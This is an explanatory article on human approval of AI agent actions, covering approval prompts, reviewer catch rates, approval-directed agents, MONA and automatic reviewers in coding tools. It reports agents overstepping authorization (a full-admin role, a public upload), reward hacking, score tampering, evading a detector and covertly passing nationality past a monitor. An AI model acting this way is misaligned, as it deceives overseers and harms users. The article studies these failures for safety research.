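# Step-by-step human approval of AI actions: its justification, its workload and what reviewers understand

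## What it means to approve an AI's actions one at a time

Step approval is a way of supervising an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on someone's behalf. The system proposes a single action, which takes effect only if a person approves it. Microsoft's documentation for one of its products describes this as "Agent proposes an action; you approve or deny". Programs that write software, operate a web browser or send email from a user's account use versions of it. AI safety researchers have also proposed it to keep control over systems whose aims nobody can check directly.

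### The approval loop

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools. It is usually built around a large language model, a program that has learned to generate text from large amounts of writing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model acts on a computer. The model receives descriptions of the available tools, such as a file editor, a browser or the computer's command line, and writes a structured request to use one of them. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. A session can run through hundreds of these rounds. Because every request passes through the harness, developers can make it ask a person before carrying one out.

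Suppose a project manager asks an agent to clean up a folder she shares with six colleagues by deleting the duplicates, sorting the rest into subfolders and telling the team where everything went. The agent lists the contents, finds two budget spreadsheets with nearly the same name and writes a request to delete the older one. At this point the deletion is a proposal, an action the agent has put forward but not yet taken.

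The harness holds the request and shows it to the manager, who is the reviewer here. She may see only the command, the command with a sentence of explanation, or a longer trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" to mean the record of planned steps, actions, reasons and screenshots that an agent's interface shows its user.

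She then decides whether to allow the deletion. A yes or no covers only this one action, but many products also offer broader answers. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four options: decline, allow once, allow this action along with future low-risk ones, and, for some accounts, always allow. Anyone who picks one of the last two approves future actions in advance, which ends step-by-step approval for that class of action.

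If the manager approves, the harness deletes the file and reports the result to the model. If she rejects the proposal, the file stays where it is and the model receives the refusal, ideally with her reason, which is that the older spreadsheet holds a colleague's comments. The agent can then propose something else, such as moving both files to an archive. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, found an acceptable way forward after more than half of the denials it received with a reason. This suggests that a rejection need not end the task, although the reviewer was a second AI model and the figure comes from use inside OpenAI, with no comparison against refusals given without a reason.

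A step has no fixed size. The reviewer gets one prompt whether the action is deleting a single spreadsheet or running a script that renames four hundred files.

### Approval at run time and approval in training

In the example, the manager gives her approval at run time, while the agent is doing real work. Her answer allows or blocks the action but doesn't change the underlying model. The reason she gives may influence the rest of the session, but tomorrow's session will start from the same model, which may well again propose deleting a spreadsheet with comments.

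Developers can also use approval in training. A person rates a proposed action, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of action more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely. The action need never take effect. For example, a rater can score a deletion in an invented folder, and the rating changes what the model proposes in every folder it later works in.

A careless approval at run time therefore lets one bad deletion through, while in training it rewards a habit, and raters who keep approving whatever looks tidy will end up with a model that proposes whatever looks tidy. On the other hand, a developer can take time to check training ratings and collect several opinions on each, while the run-time reviewer has an agent waiting for her. A company that stores its users' run-time decisions could also train on them later. Even so, the approval rates that companies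 publish for their products describe how often users give permission, and are not direct evidence of how well approval works as a training signal.

### What a person can review

In the strictest form of step-by-step approval, a person approves every request, including those that only list or open files. Few products require this. GitHub Copilot, the coding agent in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code, runs common read-only commands without asking and stops for risky ones such as deletion, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. OpenAI's Codex works freely inside a sandbox, an area that the operating system isolates from the rest of the computer, and asks before it acts outside, according to *Agent approvals & security*. As an illustration, Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would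 have interrupted a user who approved by hand.

A checkpoint is a point in the task where the agent stops and a person checks everything it has done since the last check. In the shared folder, the agent might finish the finance files and pause before it starts on the contracts. The manager would then see thirty deletions side by side and might notice a pattern that she could not have seen in any single prompt, but the files would already have been deleted.

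Under plan approval, a person approves a list of intended steps before the agent begins. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a plan mode in which the model reads files and explores but normally edits nothing until the user accepts its plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user then chooses between approving each edit by hand and leaving the edits to an automatic check. Reviewing a plan can reveal a wrong goal before any damage occurs. For example, someone who manages contracts would object to a plan to archive everything older than two years. Mistakes in execution, such as a mistyped folder name, happen after the plan is approved, so the reviewer cannot catch them at this stage.

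The largest unit is the finished result, such as the tidied folder or a list of everything that changed. Designers often combine several units. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research system that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, lets users edit the plan, requires their approval before any irreversible action and gives them a summary of the process with the final answer.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

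Magentic-UI singles out irreversible actions because the timing of a review matters most for them. If the agent puts a spreadsheet in the wrong subfolder, the manager can move it back on Friday as easily as on Monday. But the manager can't recall an email sent to all six colleagues with the wrong attachment, so someone or something has to judge irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

Damage from agents is often permanent. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Among reports of actual or demonstrated harm where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% described a loss that nobody could fully repair, 29% one that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% one that was easy to fix. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is command-line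 shorthand for that directory. People seldom publicly report a misplaced file, so the sample probably overstates how often agents' mistakes are permanent.

Whether an action can be undone depends as much on its circumstances as on the action itself. A deleted spreadsheet can be recovered only if its folder keeps old versions. Undoing an action can also get harder over time. Once a colleague has edited the archived copy of a file, for example, restoring the original creates a conflict. An action can be irreversible even if it changes nothing on the disk, as when an agent reads a password and passes it on to someone who can't be made to forget it.

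Engineers can make some irreversible actions reversible by staging them, which means holding an agent's changes apart from the real files until a person accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental filesystem, YoloFS, that does this. The agent sees its own edits and deletions as though they had happened, while the original files stay untouched. Afterward the user reads a list of files that the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and commits or discards the changes. The agent cannot commit them itself. In the shared folder, thirty prompts about deletions would become one list. Staging files doesn't help with an email or a payment, whose effects occur on someone else's machine. It also can't undo a read, so YoloFS still prompts the user by default before the agent opens anything in the user's home directory.

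### How to measure a reviewer

The approval rate is the share of all proposals that a reviewer approves. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of acceptable ones that the reviewer rejects. Only the approval rate is easy to observe, because software can calculate it by counting clicks, without a record of which proposals were harmful or wrong.

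Approval rates tend to be high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. The rate alone is little evidence of how well people review. If three reviewers each see the same 1,000 proposals, 30 of which are bad, and each rejects 30, all three have a 97% approval rate, regardless of how many of the bad proposals each one caught.

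| Reviewer | Bad proposals rejected (of 30) | Acceptable proposals rejected (of 970) | Approval rate | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Reads carefully but errs | 18 | 12 | 97% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Rejects 3% at random | about 1 | about 29 | 97% | about 3% | about 3% |

All three reviewers would get the same score in a log of clicks, even though the perfect reviewer stopped every harmful action. The random reviewer, who read none of the prompts, let about 29 harmful actions through and blocked about as many harmless ones.

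More generally, let *b* be the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate. Then

approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

The approval rate alone cannot determine all three unknowns, but it does limit the other two once *b*, the share of proposals that are bad, is known. If 10% of proposals were bad, an approval rate of 97% would mean that the reviewer caught at most 30% of them, since 100 proposals in a thousand were bad and the reviewer rejected only 30. If one proposal in a thousand were bad, at least 29 of the 30 rejections would be mistakes. To find the catch rate itself, an investigator must either plant proposals that she knows to be bad or recheck the real ones. Even then, people may disagree about whether a proposal was bad, as when a manager thinks a deletion was correct and a colleague who needed the file does not.

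### How agents ask for permission in late 2026

Coding agents have moved away from asking about every action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Claude Code in March 2026 still asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. On 14 August Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, in which a second model checks actions in the user's place. By November auto mode was the default for interactive terminal and editor sessions on every plan. An agent in that mode could sort the manager's folder without asking her, but it would probably be blocked if it tried to destroy a spreadsheet that was there before the session, unless she had named that file for deletion. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

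Cursor, a rival coding tool, made a similar change in May. *Run Modes* records that the company stopped offering its "Ask Every Time" setting to new users and a week later began recommending sandboxing combined with automatic review. A separate protection can still require approval before the agent deletes files. Copilot still asks by default, but users who want fewer prompts can have a model judge the actions. OpenAI likewise leaves automatic review off by default in the ChatGPT desktop app.

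Computer-use agents, which operate a browser or desktop much as a person would, often handle payments, messages and private data, and their makers set special approval rules for these. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers a browser extension whose newer side panel uses automatic checking by default. In every mode, the agent needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information and may not make purchases or permanently delete files. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, has a remote browser that by default asks before it uses a website. Consequential actions need a separate confirmation, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. The French company Mistral stays closest to the original design. According to its *Safety and approvals*, its agent stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything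 in an outside system.

People who study and build these systems disagree about whether the move away from asking for approval at each step is wise. Defenders of step approval hold that requiring a person's consent for each small step is the surest way to stop an agent from doing something its user would have refused. Several makers of coding agents now act on a different view, that automatic checks should handle most approvals and leave only the rare hard cases to people. Others would keep the decision with people but have them review something better than single actions, such as a plan or a staged set of changes. Much of the disagreement is about factual questions. How many prompts does a day's work produce, and when is it worth stopping? Do reviewers still read the prompts after the fiftieth, and can they tell from what they read what the command will do? How often do people spot mistakes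 in an AI's work, and how useful is their approval once the agent knows more about the task than they do?

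## The case for small steps that a person approves

Much of the case for small approved steps goes back to a December 2014 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback. Agents built on language models did not exist yet, and Christiano was asking what a far more capable system should aim at. Other researchers later turned his answer into training methods and tested them. The argument for having a person approve actions while the agent is running is simpler and partly independent of Christiano's, because a person can stop a harmful deletion by refusing it, whatever led the agent to propose it.

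### An agent that predicts approval

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of the essay on a website about making AI systems act as people intend, Christiano describes an overseer named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action if Hugh thought about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimate. If *V*(*a*) stands for Hugh's considered rating of an action *a*, the rule is

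chosen action = the *a* that maximizes E[*V*(*a*)]

where E is an average over the ratings Hugh might give, weighted by how likely Arthur thinks each one is.

A goal-directed agent instead takes whichever action it predicts will bring about a desirable outcome that its designers have described. In chess, it plays the move most likely to win, even if Hugh would call it a blunder, whereas Arthur plays the move Hugh would rate highest. An agent with the goal of leaving no duplicates in the shared folder has a reason to delete the older budget spreadsheet, along with its comments, and to finish before the manager looks. An approval-directed agent has to predict how she would rate the deletion after opening the file and reading the comments.

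Christiano concedes that this limits the agent to the weaker of the two parties' abilities, since an action has to look good to both. Arthur will never play a brilliant move that Hugh would misjudge. But Hugh doesn't have to rate the action himself. Arthur can predict how Hugh would rate it after hours of thought, with powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Arthur can also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor, so that the overseer's abilities grow along with the agent's.

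Christiano expected mistakes in such a system to stay correctable because the agent would have no incentive to hide them. Suppose Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals after a glance. The resulting agent would be sloppy, and Hugh would soon notice. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal, however, has a reason to hide the error, because anyone who found it would change the goal. The same reasoning applies to shutdown. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he considers an agent that has been firmly told to turn off but calculates that it could help more by staying on. The agent shuts down if its user would rate shutting down more highly.

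In the later essay, Christiano adds that judging actions takes far less knowledge than judging outcomes. Specifying a good future would require views about societies that do not exist yet, whereas a person guiding an agent's next action needs to know only what the agent knows. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it given the agent's evidence, not where it actually is, and the agent will do as well as that evidence allows. Whether a person can in practice learn everything a capable AI system knows is a separate difficulty, which Christiano calls a key question.

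The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Christiano's remedy is to penalize the disaster heavily and excess caution only slightly. If, for example, Hugh rated a needless detour 0.999 and crossing a doomed bridge 0, the detour would have an expected rating of about 0.999, compared with 0.99 for crossing, and Arthur would go around. Most approval prompts collect only a yes or no, which doesn't show how much is at stake.

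### Rating one action in a hundred

In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano then described a version that programmers could write with existing tools. It uses two learning programs, a proposer and a challenger. Each time the system has to act, the proposer produces an action, and 99 times in 100 the system carries it out. Otherwise, the challenger sees the action first, and it goes ahead unless the challenger objects. If the challenger objects, the system holds the action, and a person gives the proposer +1 or −1 for the quality of its proposal and the challenger +1 or −1 for whether the objection was appropriate. The proposer then has to produce a different action.

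An agent that took 10,000 actions a day would send about 100 to the challenger, and the person would see only the ones the challenger objected to. The other 9,900 should still be good, because the proposer learns only from scored actions and so chooses every action as though it will be scored. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's agenda, compares this to a tax audit, with random, thorough checks and a severe penalty for any justification that looks subversive.

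The person can start further approval-directed agents to search for faults in the proposal, and a challenger reviews every action these assistants take. Christiano regards the assistants' help as essential. His scheme rests on the hope that AI systems can explain their proposals well enough for someone to tell good from bad, and that a person with assistants can evaluate a proposal as though she were as capable as they are. It also requires that no system learn to undermine the evaluation. He once included a less capable program to guard against that by filtering what reached the person, but he withdrew it after concluding that it did not reliably help. He also expected poor performance at first, because it is much easier to train a drone on whether it flies well than to have it explain each motor command.

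Random rating protects against a single harmful act far less well than the approval prompts in a coding tool do. If an agent proposes something disastrous once, there is a 99% chance that nobody reviews it. Random rating can work only by changing what the agent tends to propose, so it is a method of training.

### Keeping the agent away from its own score

The training argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The rewards usually reflect what the designers want only imperfectly. This allows reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it.

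One form of reward hacking is tampering with the score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) first describes a method very close to step approval, in which the agent describes an action, a person scores it, and only then does the agent act. The action can't corrupt its own score because the person gives the score before the action takes effect. The DeepMind researchers considered it impractical to keep a person waiting on every step of training, so they proposed decoupled approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently, takes one and asks for a rating of the other. It learns only from the rating. If the action it takes inflates the scores, the inflation benefits whatever action the agent happened to ask about, so it does not reinforce the tampering.

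The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and could tamper with their score by pushing the blocks whose positions recorded it. An agent with ordinary training tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. Training on approval of each step reduced tampering to 18% and raised the true reward to 13.4. Decoupling reduced tampering to 6%, the same rate as for an agent whose rewards tampering could not affect, with a true reward of 13.7. The researchers also tried penalizing an agent whenever a program detected tampering, but the agent learned to evade the detector and tampered in 84% of episodes.

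The comparison favors approval in advance over detection afterward, though under conditions generous to approval. The approver was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so it had much more information than most human reviewers have. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount.

A parallel line of work, process-based supervision, rewards each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Uesato and colleagues proposed it for math word problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues developed it further in 2023. Rewarding each step makes feedback more detailed, but an agent may still learn to give up reward at one step for a larger reward later.

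### MONA and the mathematics of looking one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove that temptation. In their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", training optimizes only one step ahead, while the overseer who rates the step looks as far ahead as she can. The Google DeepMind team targets multi-step reward hacking, in which earning the undeserved reward takes at least two steps together.

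Let *r*₀ be the reward for the current step and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on the rewards for later steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes

*r*₀ + E[γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains it to maximize

*r*₀ + *A*₀

where *A*₀ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. All the later rewards have gone. Any planning for the future has to come through *A*₀, which the overseer sets without seeing what the action leads to.

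The team's programming experiment shows how this changes what an agent learns. First, a language model writes tests for a piece of code, and another model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, though not whether they cover the whole problem. The agent then writes the code and earns a reward for passing its own tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough tests earn 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and that the agent's code then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. With γ at 1, ordinary reinforcement learning uses the total reward, which is 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.8 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA uses only the 0.9 and 0.8 at the first step, so the agent learns to write thorough ones. This requires the rater to score trivial tests slightly lower, but nobody has to work out why an agent might prefer them.

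The real experiment had the same result. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, ten times with each method, using identical ratings. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA, but its code did badly on high-quality tests that the agent had never seen. MONA's agents wrote better code. The setup was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

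In a second experiment, the agent wrote a summary of a loan application that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to pass on nationality through the summary without mentioning it, and a monitoring model meant to penalize any mention almost never did so. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's decisions changed too. Agents trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing it did not affect their decisions.

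In the third experiment, an agent on a grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can also block the camera that watches the hole and receive the reward for two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the results in the first two rows below from data that the MONA team released. The third row shows the result of his best attempt to replace the perfect approval signal with one that a program learned from examples.

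| Training | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes with intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe. Heath, an independent researcher, trained his agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it hardly learned the task and had little chance to learn the hack. His pilot does show that removing the perfect approver can eliminate most of the performance, at least when training is short. Farquhar and colleagues had found that MONA tolerated a fair amount of random error in the approval signal if they trained the agent to optimize over a few more steps, but the longer horizon also made the hack more likely.

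### Where the training argument is vulnerable

Approval has to be based on a judgment made before the action's outcome is known. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary, the agent went back to using nationality. Christiano had listed hindsight among the resources Hugh might use, but this result is a reason for caution. Once the rating reflects what an action led to, the agent again has an incentive to get good-looking results by means nobody has examined.

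MONA also does not prevent a hack that fits within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognized the test questions and returned the expected answers, and the researchers had to discourage this with a penalty on long solutions. Their proof about incentives has the same limit, because a MONA agent gains nothing from influencing later rewards but still gains from making its current action look better to the rater than it is. The team argues that hacks within one step are usually easier to find, so designers should keep steps small enough to evaluate. David Lindner, one of the paper's lead researchers, said in a podcast interview with Filan (2025) that an agent has many more ways to mislead an overseer over ten steps than over one, and that over a long sequence it can drift into situations that people no longer understand.

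Filan questioned Lindner about the programming result. A rater who checks only correctness should score trivial but correct tests as highly as thorough ones, and then nothing in MONA would steer the agent away from trivial tests. Lindner thought that the model would be unlikely to start out writing trivial tests, and that the rating model probably scored thorough ones somewhat higher despite its instructions. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment therefore supports MONA when the rater has at least a vague sense that something is wrong, which Lindner considered a fair model of a human reviewer.

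Filan raised a harder objection, from a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that a person who rates a step by predicting where it leads can predict wrongly. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and its first paragraph sets up a work of propaganda. The overseer foresees a bestseller but doesn't notice that it will be propaganda, so she approves, and training rewards a plan she failed to understand. Lindner agreed that such a strategy could score well under MONA but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early moves would have to look good to the overseer for some other reason. They agreed that the danger lies with an overseer who can predict that a plan will succeed but not how, since one who foresees nothing gives the plan no special credit and one who foresees all of it objects.

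MONA makes agents safer, but almost by definition they earn less of the measured reward than agents with ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a blunder, and an agent that learned only from their approval would probably never have played it. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it, and a panel of strong players with time to think might have approved it. Lindner hopes that MONA can still go well beyond human ability, because people recognize good research ideas that they would never have had themselves. He doesn't claim that it can match the best that outcome-based training might achieve.

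The team advised against using MONA on the AI systems of January 2025 because those systems' mistakes could do only limited damage. That reason weakens as agents improve. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists myopic training with approval among several ways to limit how hard an agent optimizes, and notes that, unlike most of the others, it has been tested on frontier AI systems. The paper also acknowledges that the method reduces performance and warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

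### Stopping harm before it happens

At run time, a reviewer's refusal keeps a harmful action from happening at all, which matters most when nobody could undo it.

Blocking a mistake also keeps later steps from building on it. Suppose the agent merges two budget spreadsheits that should have stayed separate, calculates totals from the merged file and sends them to the finance office. A manager who rejects the merge has one thing to correct, but if she checks only the finished job, she has three, including totals that the finance office already has. The effect of frequent review adds up over a long task. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps, independently of one another, then 63% of hundred-step tasks will contain at least one. A reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes as they arise reduces this to 33%, and one who catches 90% reduces it to about 10%. Real mistakes are less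 independent than this; for example, once the manager has approved the merge, the totals calculated from it will look reasonable to her.

Defenders of step approval also care about who decides. The manager asked the agent to tidy a folder, but she did not agree to lose a colleague's comments and could not have listed in advance everything she would object to. An approval prompt lets her accept or refuse a particular deletion when the facts about it are available. It also leaves someone responsible who saw the proposal, could have refused it and can later be asked why she didn't. Christiano similarly argues in his first essay that when the stakes are high, the agent should sometimes consult the real Hugh even if it already predicts his answer correctly, so that it will also ask when its prediction is wrong.

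The argument from responsibility can also be used against step-by-step approval. Someone who approves her two-hundredth command without reading it is still logged as the person who decided, which may benefit the company that designed the prompt more than it benefits her. A reviewer's consent is meaningful only if she had the information and time to refuse.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies and governments use in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they operate, with measures in proportion to each system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities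 and limits, watch for anomalies and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output. According to the text at activeMind.legal, they must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard, override or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this concerns the power to intervene and doesn't require anyone to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, apart from some exemptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

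These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI inside other products. An agent that tidies folders would probably fall outside Article 14.

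### Would a predictor of approval generalize safely?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, objects to the foundation of Christiano's design, in which an approval-directed agent acts on its own prediction of what a person would approve. That prediction may be wrong in situations unlike any the agent has learned from. As Christiano summarizes the objection in a comment on Arbital, a system that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. If its measure differed from theirs, the action it rated highest could be one that kills them.

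Christiano was not persuaded by this objection. He argued that predicting people would approve of their own deaths is an obvious mistake, and that a system good enough at prediction to be dangerous should notice it or at least be uncertain. He compared good behavior to a wide crater, because an agent with only a rough idea of what people want will still ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, and those habits lead it toward the right answer over time. He conceded that the error may look absurd to us only because we are humans predicting other humans. Ryan Carey, another researcher, replied in the same thread that the crater protects an agent that stays close to what people ordinarily do, but that an agent that searches hard for the highest predicted rating may find a strange action for which the prediction is wrong.

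In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano argued that the difficulty of learning such things is an empirical question. Yudkowsky answered that the evidence may not arrive in time. He argued that a small system could learn the concept of approval perfectly on problems like those in its training, and this would reveal little about a superhuman system facing new ones. He did not object to pursuing both their approaches in parallel.

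MONA doesn't settle this dispute. It removes a reward for multi-step schemes, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still pursue one because of a disposition it acquired some other way. Approval at run time partly answers Yudkowsky because a real person sees the proposal before it takes effect, so the agent can't act on a mistaken prediction of her answer. Christiano's own scheme lacks this protection for the 99% of actions that nobody reviews. Even when a reviewer sees every proposal, the protection depends on her ability to recognize a bad one.

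### What the case assumes of the reviewer

The training and run-time arguments together need a reviewer of whom all of the following are true:

- She can judge an action before seeing its results. She need not uncover a harmful plan, but the steps toward it must strike her as at least slightly worse than the honest alternative.
- She knows roughly what the agent knows about the action, or has assistants who can tell her. She may be slower. Christiano thinks it acceptable for a person to need days to evaluate what an AI system decides in seconds.
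- When she can see that a plan will succeed, she can also see how.
- The steps she receives are small enough for her to evaluate, and too small to do unacceptable harm within a single one.
- She reads the hundredth proposal as carefully as the first.
- She refuses what she doesn't understand, even though some of it would have turned out to be brilliant.
- A persuasive description cannot win her approval for a bad action. Training on her ratings makes this harder to satisfy, because it rewards proposals that look good to her as well as proposals that are good.
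- She has the right to give the consent that the agent asks for. The manager shares her folder with six colleagues, and the comments in the older spreadsheet belong to one of them.

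## The view that automatic checks should make most approvals

Anthropic and OpenAI both doubt that most users review the hundredth proposed action as carefully as the first. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it argued that approval prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and that many click through them. On this view, a second AI model should judge the actions that carry some risk and call in a person only when needed.

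### Why hand approvals to a model

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI argue that frequent prompts make users less safe, because people who tire of them turn off the restrictions altogether, write rules that allow whole classes of command, or approve commands they don't understand. If so, an automatic check should be compared with what irritated users actually do, not with what an ideal reviewer would do. OpenAI's *running codex safely* states the resulting principle that everyday low-risk actions should proceed without friction and riskier ones should stop for review.

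In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, which keeps the sandbox but has a separate AI reviewer decide each request to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent gains no new access. In the company's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to this reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues give the reviewer its own model call because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval prompt as another obstacle.

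Anthropic gives two examples from its own staff of actions that the check blocked. In one, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. In the other, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

An automatic check that stopped every doubtful action would bring back the interruptions of step-by-step approval. In a December 2025 post about its automatic code reviewer, OpenAI argued that people bypass slow or noisy safeguards, and it accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer faults in order to make its warnings worth reading. Anthropic made a similar trade-off in Claude Code.

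### How the check in Claude Code works

In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, many actions never reach the check. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project folder because the user can review those edits later with version control, software that records each change to a project. Users' own narrow rules still apply, but Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages or changing files elsewhere, go to a language model with written instructions on what to block. The main categories to block are destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on sources the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing other people's review.

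The model first acts as a fast filter, giving a one-word answer without reasoning, under an instruction to lean toward blocking. If the filter allows the action, it goes ahead. If the filter blocks it, the model reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. This slower second check is mainly meant to let through harmless actions that the filter blocked.

In both stages, the model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic's engineers left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the model to approve an action, and the results because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. When they included both, the check did worse on overreaching actions. When they instead removed the user's messages too, leaving only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest overreaching actions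 but blocked things that users had clearly requested. OpenAI's reviewer reads more, including the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results.

After a block, Claude receives a reason and looks for another way to do the job. According to Anthropic's current documentation, approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, users can't change these limits, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Codex instead ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

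These limits call in the user when the agent is repeatedly blocked, not when the check's result is uncertain. If the check wrongly approves an action, no person sees it beforehand. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a system closer to the stated ideal, which Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built before auto mode came out. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released its own version. Claude Code users can still write rules that force a prompt for particular actions, but they have to know in advance which ones they want to see.

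### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorized, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Acceptable actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
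| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The filter alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions. The second judgment cut this to about 40 but more than doubled the share of overreaching actions that got through.

The 0.4% figure is a fairly precise estimate for Anthropic's own staff, but the 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample of Claude's overreaching actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample was not random, because each case came from a session in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. It therefore leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic explains that the set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in real work, and someone has to record and label it.

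Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 actions overreach. At these rates, the check would stop about eight of them and miss two, while also blocking about 40 acceptable actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. Anthropic can tolerate this because a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry, while a missed overreach may destroy a database.

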